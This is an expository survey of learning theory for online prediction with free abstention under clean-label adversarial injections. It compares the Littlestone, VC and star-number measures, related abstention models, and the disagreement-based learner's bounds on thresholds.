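# Abstention in online prediction when an adversary injects correctly labelled examples

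## The prediction game and how its errors are counted

Online prediction is a branch of learning theory in which a learner receives examples one at a time, guesses a label of 0 or 1 for each, and then sees the correct label. Theorists have mostly studied two versions. In the stochastic version, every example comes independently from one fixed probability distribution, and good learners make few mistakes. In the adversarial version, an opponent picks the examples, and on many simple problems no learner does well. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, proposed a game between these two. The examples come at random, but an adversary may insert any number of its own, always with correct labels. The learner may decline to answer, and doing so on an inserted example is not counted as an error, but the learner never finds out which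 examples were inserted.

The number of mistakes a learner must make in this game, and the number of abstentions it must waste on ordinary examples, depend on how complicated the prediction problem is. The two standard measures of that complexity disagree widely on one very simple problem, and this disagreement is the reason for introducing the game.

### Prediction with a fixed target

The game without abstention goes back to Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988). The learner knows a class F of functions, each of which labels every point of some domain 0 or 1. One function in the class, the target f\*, labels all the examples, but the learner does not know which one. The learner's score is the largest number of mistakes it makes on any target and any sequence of points. A bound on this score holds for every order of points, so it does not limit when the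 mistakes occur. Littlestone noted that the sequence may repeat one easy point for a very long time before it turns to points the learner does not know how to label.

The learner's knowledge consists of the version space, which is the set of functions in the class that agree with every label revealed so far. For example, the class of thresholds on [0, 1] contains, for each number a between 0 and 1, the function that labels a point x as 1 if x ≥ a and as 0 otherwise. Once the learner has seen that 0.2 has label 0 and 0.7 has label 1, the version space contains the thresholds with 0.2 < a ≤ 0.7. All of these give 0.9 the label 1, so its label is settled. The label of 0.5 is still open because some of them give it 0 and others give it 1. The disagreement region is the set of all such points, which here are those strictly between 0.2 and 0.7.

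For a finite class F, Littlestone described a simple strategy called the halving algorithm, in which the learner predicts whatever the majority of the version space predicts. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining functions, so the learner makes at most log₂|F| mistakes. Infinite classes need a different measure because this bound is finite only when F is.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how freely a class of functions can label a set of points. A class shatters a set if its functions produce every possible labelling of the points with 0s and 1s. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter the single point 0.5, since a = 0.3 gives it label 1 and a = 0.8 gives it label 0. They shatter no pair, because no threshold gives label 1 to the smaller point and 0 to the larger, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals,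 which give label 1 inside [a, b] and 0 outside, have VC dimension 2. They can label two points in all four ways, but they cannot shatter three points because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

The Littlestone dimension measures how long an adversary can keep forcing a learner to make mistakes when it chooses each point based on the labels so far. The adversary's plan can be represented as a binary tree. Each node holds a point to present, and its two branches show what to present next if the label is 0 or 1. The class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to the bottom, some function in the class agrees with all the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. An adversary who follows such a tree can declare every prediction wrong, and some function in the class will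 still fit all the announced labels.

For a small example take the functions that are 1 at exactly one point and 0 everywhere else. A learner that predicts 0 until it first sees a 1 makes a single mistake, after which it knows the target. The Littlestone dimension is 1, no matter how many points the domain has. (The halving bound of log₂|F| can be far too pessimistic here.)

Littlestone also gave a deterministic learner with the best possible worst-case mistake bound. Each new point splits the version space in two by label, and the learner predicts the label of the part with the larger Littlestone dimension. Each mistake therefore lowers the Littlestone dimension of the version space by at least one. The resulting bound is exactly the Littlestone dimension of the original class.

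Randomizing predictions can reduce a learner's expected number of mistakes, but by no more than half, as Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz showed in *Agnostic Online Learning*. In their proof, which matters later, the adversary picks a random path down the tree before the game starts, without watching the learner, and every prediction along the path is wrong with probability one half. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) showed in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* that the lowest expected number of mistakes a randomized learner can guarantee is exactly half the largest average depth of a tree that the class shatters.

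### The gap at thresholds

The Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension, because an adversary can present the points of a shattered set one after another, which gives a shattered tree with one level per point. It can be much larger. Littlestone's example was the class of 2ⁿ thresholds on a line of 2ⁿ − 1 points, which has VC dimension 1 but an optimal mistake bound of n, so an adversary can force ten mistakes with 1,023 points.

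When points can come from the whole interval [0, 1], there is no limit on the number of errors. The adversary first presents 0.5. If the learner predicts 0, the label is 1, the boundary lies at or below 0.5, and the next point is 0.25. If the learner predicts 1, the label is 0 and the next point is 0.75. Each round halves the interval that can contain the boundary, but that interval always contains more real numbers, so the adversary never runs out of points. Over T rounds, a deterministic learner is wrong every time, and a randomized learner is wrong half the time in expectation.

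Yet the same class is easy to learn on random data. Suppose the points are drawn independently from one distribution and the learner always predicts with some threshold from its version space. On round t it can err only if the new point lands in the disagreement region, which makes that point the closest to the boundary on its side among the t points so far. At most two points fit this description, one on each side, and the t points are equally likely to have arrived in any order, so the newest is one of them with probability at most 2/t. Summing over T rounds gives roughly 2 ln T expected mistakes. In a million rounds that is fewer than 30, compared with half a million or more when the adversary chooses the points.

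More generally, finite VC dimension is enough for learning from random data, while a finite mistake bound against an adversary requires finite Littlestone dimension. Goel and colleagues recall from earlier work that an adversary can force a number of mistakes proportional to T on exactly the classes that contain arbitrarily large threshold problems. Linear classifiers in the plane are one such class, since sliding a line parallel to itself produces a family of thresholds.

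### The protocol

The game of Goel and colleagues starts from this gap. Before the first round the adversary fixes a clean distribution μ over the domain and a target f\* in the class F. The learner knows F but not f\*. Whether it knows μ is a separate question, and the two cases lead to very different results. The game then runs for T rounds, where T is called the horizon. On round t:

1. The adversary decides whether to inject. It sets cₜ = 1 if it does and cₜ = 0 if it does not.
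2. If cₜ = 0, the round is clean, and nature draws the example xₜ from μ independently of the past. If cₜ = 1, the round is injected, and the adversary picks any xₜ in the domain.
3. The learner sees xₜ and gives an answer ŷₜ, which is 0, 1 or ⊥. The symbol ⊥ means that it abstains.
4. The learner sees the true label yₜ = f\*(xₜ).

The learner never sees cₜ.

The adversary decides whether to inject an example before it sees the clean draw, so it controls when clean examples arrive but has no influence on their values. Nearly every positive result in the subject depends on this lack of influence. If the adversary could see the draw first, it could let through only the draws it liked, such as those close to the boundary, and the examples on clean rounds would no longer be a fair sample from μ.

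The game has two error counts:

Mistakes = Σₜ 1[ŷₜ ∈ {0, 1} and ŷₜ ≠ yₜ]

Clean abstentions = Σₜ 1[cₜ = 0 and ŷₜ = ⊥]

Both sums run over all T rounds, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A wrong prediction counts on any round, but an abstention counts only on a clean round. Goel and colleagues add the two sums. Edelman and Goel (2026) do the same in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* and call the total the combined error. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, keep the two sums separate because a learner can often reduce one by letting the other grow.

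In an invented game of eight rounds, the class is thresholds on [0, 1], the target's boundary is at a = 0.6, and the clean distribution is uniform.

| Round | Source (hidden from the learner) | Example | Learner's answer | True label | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | 0.83 | abstains | 1 | clean abstention |
| 2 | clean | 0.21 | 1 | 0 | mistake |
| 3 | injected | 0.52 | abstains | 0 | none |
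| 4 | injected | 0.66 | 0 | 1 | mistake |
| 5 | clean | 0.91 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 6 | injected | 0.59 | abstains | 0 | none |
| 7 | clean | 0.62 | abstains | 1 | clean abstention |
| 8 | clean | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | none |

The learner makes two mistakes, one on a clean round and one on an injected round, and both count equally. It also abstains four times, but only the two abstentions on clean rounds count, so its combined error is 4. By the end, it has narrowed the boundary to 0.59 < a ≤ 0.62, largely because of points that the adversary injected.

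### Correct labels, hidden sources

Researchers call this kind of attack "clean-label". The adversary chooses which example the learner faces, but the target function alone determines its label. The adversary may present any point in the domain, including points that the clean distribution would never produce. It may repeat a point many times, place many points near the boundary, or inject examples on every round. It may not flip a label or use labels that no function in the class could have produced.

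Because every label is correct, the learner never eliminates the target when it eliminates functions that contradict a label, and the version space never becomes empty. But an injected example can cause the learner to make a mistake in that round, as in round 4 of the game above. It can also make the past examples less representative of the clean distribution μ. If the adversary had injected the point 0.59 five hundred times, a learner that estimated μ from its history would have concluded that nearly all examples lie just under the boundary. Goel and colleagues remark that the game combines attacks on training data with attacks on the examples a learner must classify, which the literature on robust learning usually treats separately.

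Correct labels give much less protection in a related offline problem, clean-label poisoning, where an attacker adds correctly labelled examples to a training set to make the resulting classifier err on one chosen test point. Edelman and Goel cite earlier work showing that even half-planes are not robustly learnable under this attack unless the data keep some distance from the dividing line. They explain that the online game is easier for the learner because an attacker who uses hundreds of examples to spoil one clean prediction causes only one mistake, provided that the learner abstained or answered correctly on those examples.

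The learner also cannot compute its own score. It can count its mistakes because it sees the true label after every prediction, but it cannot count its clean abstentions because they depend on cₜ, which it does not observe. In the eight-round game, the learner knows that it made two mistakes and abstained four times. As far as it knows, anywhere from zero to four of those abstentions count against it, since 0.52 and 0.59 are ordinary draws from a uniform distribution. A learner that abstains too readily therefore gets no feedback that it is doing so.

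Goel and colleagues call identifying the adversary's injected examples one-sample outlier detection and regard it as nearly impossible, because the learner would have to determine from a single point whether that point came from μ. The learner does not have to do this, because it may predict on injected examples as long as it is right. In the threshold game, it can determine with certainty the label of any point outside the disagreement region, regardless of who chose the point.

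### Always abstaining and never abstaining

A learner can keep one of the two counts at zero by always abstaining or never abstaining. If it always abstains, it makes no mistakes, but it has T clean abstentions when the adversary injects nothing. If it never abstains, it has no clean abstentions, but an adversary that injects on every round makes the game fully adversarial. On thresholds, that adversary can force T mistakes, or T/2 in expectation if the learner randomizes.

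Tossing a fair coin each round to choose between the strategies is no better. If every round is clean, the learner makes T/2 clean abstentions on average. If every round is injected along a random path of the threshold tree, it predicts half the time and is wrong on half of those predictions, for an average of T/4 mistakes. All three strategies suffer an error proportional to the horizon T, so their error per round does not shrink as T grows. Researchers want a learner for which both counts are sublinear, meaning that each becomes negligible relative to T as T grows.

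This goal is attainable only because abstaining on injected rounds is free. Suppose that half of the rounds were injected, all at points whose labels are open, and that every abstention carried a fixed penalty. On each of those T/2 rounds, the learner would either incur the penalty or run a substantial risk of a mistake, so its total error would again grow in proportion to T. Yu and Blanchard therefore describe free abstention as essentially necessary when a large fraction of the data may be corrupt.

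### Two kinds of adversary, two kinds of feedback

The difficulty of the game also depends on what the adversary can see. An oblivious adversary fixes in advance the rounds on which it will inject and the examples it will insert. An adaptive adversary may base its decisions on everything so far, including the clean examples and the learner's answers, but it must still choose cₜ before the clean draw of round t.

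Obliviousness is a weaker restriction than it sounds, because the adversary picks the target and the clean distribution and can therefore place points right beside the boundary without observing anything. Guarantees against oblivious adversaries cover every schedule of injections, including one designed with knowledge of the learner's algorithm. However, an oblivious adversary cannot respond to the clean examples that are actually drawn. If the first ones fall at 0.21 and 0.83, an adaptive adversary sees which stretch is still open and can aim for the middle of it. It can also interfere with any statistics the learner gathers about the clean distribution. Yu and Blanchard give this as the reason adaptive adversaries are so much harder to handle when that distribution is unknown.

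Goel and colleagues mention an even stronger adversary that never commits to a target function and only has to keep its labels consistent with some function in the class. Their learner for a known clean distribution also works against this adversary.

The protocol above has full feedback, in which the learner sees the label after every round. Under censored feedback, it sees the label only if it predicted. If the learner in the eight-round game had given the same answers under censored feedback, the labels of rounds 1, 3, 6 and 7 would have stayed hidden, and it would have finished knowing only that 0.37 < a ≤ 0.66, a range almost ten times as wide as with full feedback. Abstaining therefore has another disadvantage under censored feedback, because the learner loses the information in the label. It can still count its mistakes exactly.

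### Who pays for an abstention

These papers have several intended applications, which differ in who is considered worse off when a system declines to answer.

Goel and colleagues start from medical diagnosis, where a system predicts an illness from a patient's symptoms. When the symptoms are unusual, or point to a disease outside the system's competence, it is safer to make no prediction than to guess. Their other example is a self-driving car that hands control to the driver in weather it has not met in training. Yu and Blanchard add content moderation, where an abstention could trigger a cautious default policy. In these cases, unnecessary abstentions burden ordinary users, such as a patient with a textbook complaint who has to wait for a doctor, or a driver who has to take over on a clear road. The game counts these abstentions as errors. It does not count abstentions on unusual patients,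 on the view that a referral was the right outcome anyway. But both kinds of referral take the same amount of a doctor's time, which the error count leaves out. The rule therefore suits a hospital where unusual cases would have gone to a doctor regardless much better than one with few doctors and many unusual cases.

*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where it is easier to defend not penalising abstentions on injected inputs. When a program reaches a branch, a point at which it continues in one of two ways depending on some condition, the system running it can wait until the condition resolves, or it can guess the outcome and start on the predicted branch straight away, which is known as speculative execution. A correct guess gets useful work done earlier, and a wrong guess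 wastes computation. On ordinary workloads, an abstention forfeits the speedup that a correct guess would have brought. On injected inputs, the aim is only to be no slower than a machine that never speculates, so an abstention loses nothing, because both machines wait for the condition to resolve.

The branch example also fits the feedback rule, because the program eventually evaluates the condition and reveals the correct label whether or not the predictor guessed. A hospital's system gets full feedback only if the doctor's eventual diagnosis is reported back to it; otherwise its feedback is censored. The fixed target is a harder assumption for the branch example to meet, because the branch's outcome must be a function, from a class known in advance, of what the predictor can observe. A real program's branches may well depend on data that the predictor never sees.

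## How the cost rule differs from other models of abstention

Most earlier models of abstention penalize every abstention, which makes a large difference when injections are common. Suppose 400 of 1,000 rounds are injected, and a learner abstains on all 400 and on 10 clean rounds and makes 5 mistakes on the rest. The injection game counts only the clean abstentions and the mistakes, so the learner's combined error is 10 + 5 = 15. If every abstention added 0.3 and every mistake added 1, the total would be 410 × 0.3 + 5 = 128.

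The two rules can also rank learners differently. Suppose a bolder learner matches the cautious one on the clean rounds but answers on all 400 injected rounds and gets 100 of them wrong. At 0.3 per abstention, its total loss is 10 × 0.3 + 105 = 108, which is lower than the cautious learner's. In the injection game, its loss is 115, while the cautious learner's is 15.

The other models also differ in who chooses the examples and in what the learner sees before it has to answer.

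| Model | Who chooses the examples | Which abstentions cost something | What the learner has in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection game | chance on clean rounds, an adversary on the others | those on clean rounds | the class, and in some versions the clean distribution |
| Fixed price, online | usually an adversary | all, at the same price | a set of experts |
| No mistakes, or a limited number | an adversary | all | the class |
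| Offline, with separate limits on mistakes and false rejections | chance, but an adversary may replace any test example | those on unaltered test examples | labelled training examples and the whole unlabelled test set |
| Offline, fixed price | the same | all, at the same price | the same |
| Testable learning with distribution shift | chance, with any test distribution | rejecting the whole test set, if it comes from the training distribution | the same |

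### A fixed price for every abstention

Models with a fixed penalty for abstaining usually start from Chow's work of 1970. A mistake has a penalty of 1, and an abstention has a penalty of c, which is below 1/2. A learner that gives the likelier label probability p has an expected penalty of 1 − p if it predicts, so it should abstain when 1 − p is greater than c. At c = 0.3, it should abstain whenever it is less than 70 per cent sure. If c were above 1/2, tossing a coin would have a lower expected penalty than abstaining. The rule makes sense for noisy labels, as when two patients with the same symptoms have different illnesses. In the injection game, a function fixes every label, so the learner is uncertain only about which function that is.

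*Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (Neu and Zhivotovskiy, 2020) applies the fixed abstention penalty to streams in which an adversary chooses everything, including the labels. On each round the learner sees the predictions of N experts, which could be the N functions of a finite class. It tries to minimize its regret, which is its total loss minus the number of mistakes the best expert makes. The learner takes a vote that gives more weight to experts with fewer past mistakes. If a share p of the weight backs the more popular label, the learner abstains with probability 2(1 − p) and otherwise predicts that label. The probability of abstaining rises from 0 when the experts are unanimous to 1 when the weight is evenly split.

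The expected regret of this learner is at most ln N / (2(1 − 2c)), however long the stream. With 1,000 experts and c = 0.3, that is less than 9. A learner that must answer every time can only guarantee regret of order √(T ln N) over T rounds, and the standard bound for 1,000 experts and a million rounds is about 1,860. Abstaining helps this much because it has a smaller expected loss than a coin toss on the rounds where the vote is close.

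This result assumes that the learner sees the label even after it abstains. In *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017), a learner that abstains doesn't see the label. The experts may abstain too, and the learner can't tell how those that predicted would have fared. The paper is mainly about random streams, but it also shows that on an adversarial stream with K experts, the learner's regret is at most √(2(c² + 1)T ln K), or about 3,900 with the same figures. Neu and Zhivotovskiy thought it unclear whether refining the techniques behind this bound could remove the dependence on T.

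Charging a fixed cost c for each abstention does not help with infinite classes such as thresholds on [0, 1], where an adversary can force an average loss of at least c per round. With c = 0.3, the adversary can force a total loss of at least 300,000 over a million rounds, although the target threshold makes no mistakes.

### A limit on mistakes

In 2008 Li, Littman and Walsh proposed a stricter model, "knows what it knows" learning, in which the learner may abstain but may never be wrong. On a finite class F, it can answer only when all functions in the version space agree. Each time it abstains, the label eliminates at least one function, so it abstains at most |F| − 1 times. On the 1,024 thresholds over 1,023 points, an adversary can force 1,023 abstentions by presenting the points in order from the left and labelling them all 0, whereas the halving algorithm, which always answers, makes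 at most ten mistakes.

Sayedi and colleagues relaxed the model in 2010 by allowing k mistakes, which reduced the number of abstentions to (k + 1)|F|^(1/(k+1)). For the same thresholds with one mistake allowed, that number is 64. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the exact trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for deterministic learners on any class.

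Zhang and Chaudhuri start from Littlestone's tree and add to each node the label the adversary will reveal if the learner abstains there. The extended Littlestone dimension for a budget of k mistakes is the largest m for which some tree forces every learner within that budget into at least m rounds that end in a mistake or an abstention. On each round, the optimal learner picks whichever of its three possible answers leaves the fewest such rounds in the worst case. For the 1,024 thresholds, their formula gives 1,023 rounds if no mistakes are allowed, 44 if one is allowed, 18 for two and 12 for three.

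On some infinite classes, the first permitted mistake makes an even bigger difference. One example is the class of functions that are 1 on at most one point of an infinite domain. A learner that may never be wrong has to abstain on every new point until it finds the one labelled 1, which may never happen. A learner that may be wrong once can predict 0 on every new point and will make at most one mistake, without ever abstaining.

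For thresholds on [0, 1], the extended dimension is infinite for every finite k, because the adversary can always choose another point whose label is not determined by the earlier examples. In the injection game, the learner can abstain on all of those points without penalty.

### When the learner can see the whole test set

The models closest to the injection game are offline. In *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), the learner fits a classifier h to n labelled training examples from a distribution P. An adversary then takes n test examples drawn from P and replaces as many as it likes. The adversary knows P, the target, h and the learner's algorithm, but the target still determines the labels. The learner sees the whole altered test set, without labels, before deciding which examples to classify with h and which to reject.

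Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for a function in the class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test examples it has not yet rejected. If it finds one, it rejects every point on which the two disagree and searches again. For example, suppose 1,000 training examples leave a gap between 0.2, labelled 0, and 0.7, labelled 1, and h puts its boundary at 0.45. If 300 of the 1,000 test examples lie between 0.46 and 0.6, a threshold at 0.65 disagrees with h on all of them, so the learner rejects them. If only three test examples lie there, the learner classifies them and may misclassify all three.

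The search stops only when h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the examples that remain, because otherwise the target would be a function of the kind the algorithm is searching for. The algorithm also never rejects a training example. Clean test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so a rule this simple that rejects none of the training examples will reject few clean test examples.

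With probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of mistakes and the fraction of clean test examples rejected are each at most

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

For thresholds with a million test examples and δ = 0.01, that comes to about 6,500 mistakes and 6,500 false rejections. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some classes, no learner can bring the sum of the two fractions below order √(d/n).

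Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, keep this set-up but charge a price α for every abstention. For each way of choosing which test examples to skip, their learner works out the highest cost that any function consistent with the training labels could cause, and it picks the choice for which this cost is lowest. The calculation uses only the training labels and the test examples, all of which the learner has. With probability at least 1 − δ, its total cost over the n test examples is at most

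α × (number of altered examples) + 2d log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ).

With 1,000 test examples, 400 of them altered, and α = 0.3, this is about 149 for thresholds, again with δ = 0.01. A learner that knew which examples were altered and skipped only those would have a cost of 120. For a million test examples, the extra cost is only about 49, compared with the thousands of errors in the previous bound. Kalai and Kanade avoid the √(d/n) barrier because they do not separately limit the rejection of clean examples. Their total also includes a cost for each altered example, while the total in the injection game does not.

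### Rejecting the whole test set

Rejectron has to find the function in a class that makes the fewest errors on a labelled data set, which is computationally hard for many simple classes. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) looked for faster algorithms by letting the learner reject the whole test set. If the learner accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on the test distribution. If the training and test distributions are the same, it must accept with high probability. Otherwise it may reject.

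Many of these algorithms check whether the averages of products of a few coordinates in the test set match their expected values under the training distribution. If they match, a low-degree polynomial that fits the training data will also fit the test data, because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial. For half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin, a related test gives a polynomial-time algorithm when the training distribution is, for example, Gaussian. For convex sets under a Gaussian distribution, however, any such learner needs time exponential in the number of coordinates, much more than ordinary learning without a shift.

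This rule is generous to the learner. If 1 per cent of the test distribution has changed, the learner may reject everything, including the unchanged 99 per cent. In the injection game, a learner that abstained on a whole stream because of a few injected examples would be penalised for almost T clean abstentions.

Even so, Klivans, Patel and colleagues showed in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) how to turn an efficient learner of this kind into an efficient one that rejects examples individually. The result holds when the learner has to work for every training distribution. They had already shown the reverse conversion in their 2023 paper.

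If the original learner accepts, the new learner uses its classifier and rejects no examples. If the original learner rejects, it has distinguished a set of m test examples from a set of m training examples. Its answer must therefore change at some point as the examples in one set are replaced one at a time with those in the other, so a single example provides a small amount of evidence, of order 1/m, about where it came from. Klivans and colleagues amplify this evidence by dividing the domain into regions. In some regions, the original learner accepts and supplies a classifier. Other regions contain almost only training examples and have little effect on the test error. The new learner rejects the examples in the remaining regions, which contain almost only test examples.

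*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) showed that an efficient method for rejecting examples individually would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even if it worked only for conjunctions, which are functions that require several conditions to hold at once. Because of the equivalence, rejecting the whole test set is just as hard when the training distribution is unrestricted, and similar barriers exist for half-spaces. These results do not apply directly to the injection game, where the learner has one mixed stream instead of separate samples from two distributions.

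### One example at a time

An online learner has to answer each example before it sees the next. In the threshold example above, it would have to answer at 0.5 without knowing whether 299 more points from the gap will follow or none. Batch size also matters offline. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that with n training and m test examples, the fractions of mistakes and false rejections cannot together fall below order √(d/min{m, n}) for some classes, and an online learner in effect has m = 1.

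A contaminated history does less damage if the learner knows how many clean examples it contains. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an adversary can add any number of correctly labelled examples to the training set without weakening their bounds, provided the n clean ones remain. But in the injection game the learner does not know n. If 990 of its past 1,000 examples were injected, only ten clean draws support the conclusion that clean examples rarely land in the gap.

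In the offline setting, an adversary can find one example that the classifier h gets wrong and fill the test set with copies of it. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this with handwritten letters, where any method that ignores the test set when deciding what to reject will fail. An online learner with full feedback sees the correct label after every round, so copies after the first do no harm.

Moving online weakens the guarantee less than these difficulties suggest. The offline bound on the number of errors, rather than their fraction, grows like √(dn), up to a logarithmic factor. Blanchard and colleagues reach the same order online, √(dT), with an unknown clean distribution. For arbitrary classes of finite VC dimension, however, their guarantee covers only oblivious adversaries, while the offline adversary may see everything before it alters the test set.

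### Poisoned history and hostile questions

Goel and colleagues see their game as combining two kinds of attack, of which clean-label poisoning is the one on training data. Suppose the correct label is 0 below 0.4 and 1 above it. The training set contains 0.2 with label 0 and 0.7 with label 1, and the learner puts its boundary halfway between them, at 0.45. It then labels the test point 0.35 correctly. If an attacker adds 0.42 with its correct label, 1, the learner's boundary moves to 0.31 and it labels 0.35 incorrectly.

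For thresholds, a learner can defend itself simply by putting the boundary at the smallest example with label 1. Additional correct examples can then only move the boundary closer to the target's. Half-planes have no such defence in general.

A test-time attack chooses a hard test point and leaves the training set unchanged. The defence that works for thresholds under poisoning fails against this attack. An adversary can ask about 0.69, then 0.68, then 0.67, and the learner will wrongly answer 0 each time until the points reach the target's boundary. With smaller steps, the adversary can cause as many mistakes as it likes.

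Online, a single injected example can cause one mistake when it arrives and another on a later clean draw. When 0.42 arrives, the halfway learner answers 0, which is wrong. The example then joins its history and moves the boundary to 0.31, so the learner also gets the next clean draw wrong if it is 0.35. A learner that abstains between 0.2 and 0.7 is not penalized for abstaining on 0.42, and it learns from the label that the boundary lies between 0.2 and 0.42. It is still penalized for abstaining on a clean draw such as 0.35, but for thresholds the adversary's examples can only narrow the gap in which it abstains.

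## Predicting only when the label is certain

The simplest learner for the injection game predicts if every function in the version space gives a new example the same label, and otherwise abstains. It therefore abstains exactly inside the disagreement region. Goel and colleagues call this the disagreement-based learner and use it as a warm-up for their own algorithms. The target never leaves the version space, so any label on which the whole version space agrees must be correct. The learner therefore makes no mistakes on any stream, and its combined error is its number of clean abstentions.

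The learner checks whether some function in the class fits the history with the new example labelled 0, and whether some function fits it with the example labelled 1. If both exist, it abstains. It can do this without knowing the clean distribution or listing the functions in the version space. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) points out that the checks are efficient for linear classifiers, since each one only requires deciding whether a hyperplane can separate two finite sets of points. The learner does need full feedback. It would never learn anything under censored feedback, because only labels inside the disagreement region give it new information, and it abstains on every example there.

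### The bound for thresholds

On thresholds, this learner is expected to abstain on only about 2 ln T clean examples. The proof extends the earlier argument for purely random data, which gave the same number of expected mistakes.

We can ignore the injected examples at first because they never make the label of a clean example less certain. A correct label can only remove functions from the version space, which can only shrink the disagreement region. So if the learner abstains on the n-th clean example, it would also have abstained had it seen only the earlier clean examples.

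As before, at most two of any n clean examples would have had uncertain labels if they had arrived last, namely the closest one on each side of the boundary. In the eight-round game, the boundary was at 0.6 and the clean examples were 0.21, 0.37, 0.62, 0.83 and 0.91. If 0.37 had arrived last, its label would have been uncertain, because the other clean examples leave a gap from 0.21 to 0.62. The same is true of 0.62, but the labels of the other three would have been certain.

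The last step uses exchangeability. Random variables are exchangeable if they have the same joint distribution in every order, as independent draws from one distribution do. The last of the n clean examples is therefore among the two nearest the boundary with probability at most 2/n, which is 2/5 for the five examples above. (In the game itself 0.37 did come last, but the adversary had already injected 0.52 and 0.59 with label 0, which settled it.)

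A probability is never more than 1, so the expected number of clean abstentions over T rounds is at most

1 + 1 + 2/3 + 2/4 + … + 2/T ≈ 2 ln T + 0.15.

For T = 10,000 this comes to 18.6.

Goel and colleagues give the chance of abstaining as 1/n in their text, but the correct figure is 2/n, which their total of 2 log T requires. With a uniform clean distribution, a boundary at 0.6 and no injections, the exact expected number of abstentions in 10,000 rounds is 18.1, whereas a chance of 1/n per round would allow only 9.8.

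### Why an adaptive adversary does no harm

The proof treats every order of the clean examples as equally likely. Goel and colleagues argue that it still holds when an adaptive adversary chooses its injections after seeing earlier clean examples. The rounds on which clean examples arrive may then depend on their values, but the adversary controls only where those examples fall in the stream, and the proof depends only on their values.

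This is enough because the clean values can be treated as a list of T draws made before the game starts, with the next one revealed in each clean round. Clean draws are independent of the past, so this does not change the game. The list alone determines whether its n-th value is one of the two closest to the boundary among the first n. The adversary can delay the n-th value by injecting examples first, but it cannot skip it or swap it with a later one. It can also stop allowing clean rounds, which can only reduce the number of clean abstentions.

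The argument works only if the target is fixed before the draws. If the adversary could move the boundary after seeing clean examples, which two points are nearest could depend on the order in which the points arrived.

The clean examples need not be independent, as long as they are exchangeable. Blanchard and colleagues make the same observation about their learner for an unknown clean distribution and an oblivious adversary under full feedback. That learner's guarantees still hold if the adversary picks all the clean examples, provided that they arrive in random order.

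### Never being wrong

The same rule appears in perfect selective classification, where a learner may decline to classify but must be certain never to make an error. In the version El-Yaniv and Wiener studied, the learner receives m random labelled examples and then classifies new draws from the same distribution. Its coverage is the probability that it classifies a new draw.

No rule that is certain to be right has greater coverage than the disagreement-based one, which predicts wherever all functions in the version space agree. Suppose a rule also predicts at a point x₀ where two of these functions differ. At least one of them contradicts the prediction, and that function could be the target. If the distribution puts a little probability on x₀ and the rest on the training examples, the learner may well receive the same training set and then face x₀, where it would be wrong. In the injection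 game, the adversary can present x₀ directly. A learner that must never make a mistake therefore has to abstain throughout the disagreement region, even if that region stays large.

Active learning uses the rule to reduce the number of labels needed. An active learner sees unlabelled examples and chooses which labels to request. The strategy that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed in 1994 requests a label exactly when the example lies in the disagreement region, so it requests labels as often as the disagreement-based learner abstains. On 10,000 random points and a threshold target, it requests about 18 labels and infers the rest.

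### The star number

Thresholds are easy for this rule because at most two examples in any set could be uncertain. The corresponding number for other classes is the star number, which Hanneke and Yang (2014) defined in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*. Points x₁, …, xₛ form a star set if the class contains functions h₀, h₁, …, hₛ such that, among these points, each hᵢ differs from h₀ only at xᵢ. The star number s is the size of the largest star set, or infinity if there is no largest one.

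The star number of thresholds is 2. If h₀ has its boundary at 0.5 and the points are 0.4 and 0.7, moving the boundary to 0.3 flips only the label of 0.4, and moving it to 0.8 flips only the label of 0.7. With three points, at least two are on the same side of h₀'s boundary, and moving the boundary far enough to flip the farther one also flips the nearer one.

The threshold proof extends to any class with finite star number s. Take n clean examples. If one of them would be uncertain when seen last, then some function in the class agrees with the target on the other n − 1 and differs from it on that one. Such examples form a star set with the target as h₀, so there are at most s of them. The chance that the n-th clean example is uncertain is therefore at most s/n, and the expected number of clean abstentions is of order s log T. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke,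 2015) proves a high-probability version: after m random examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the disagreement region has probability at most a constant times (s + ln(1/δ))/m.

A large star number also makes abstentions unavoidable for a learner that must never be wrong. Suppose the clean distribution is uniform over a star set of M points and the target is h₀. When xᵢ first appears, the function hᵢ still fits every label seen so far, so the learner must abstain. If M is a million and T is 10,000, few draws repeat and the learner abstains about 9,950 times on average. When the star number is infinite, the adversary can make M arbitrarily large. The disagreement-based learner therefore has a sublinear guarantee for every clean distribution exactly when the star number is finite.

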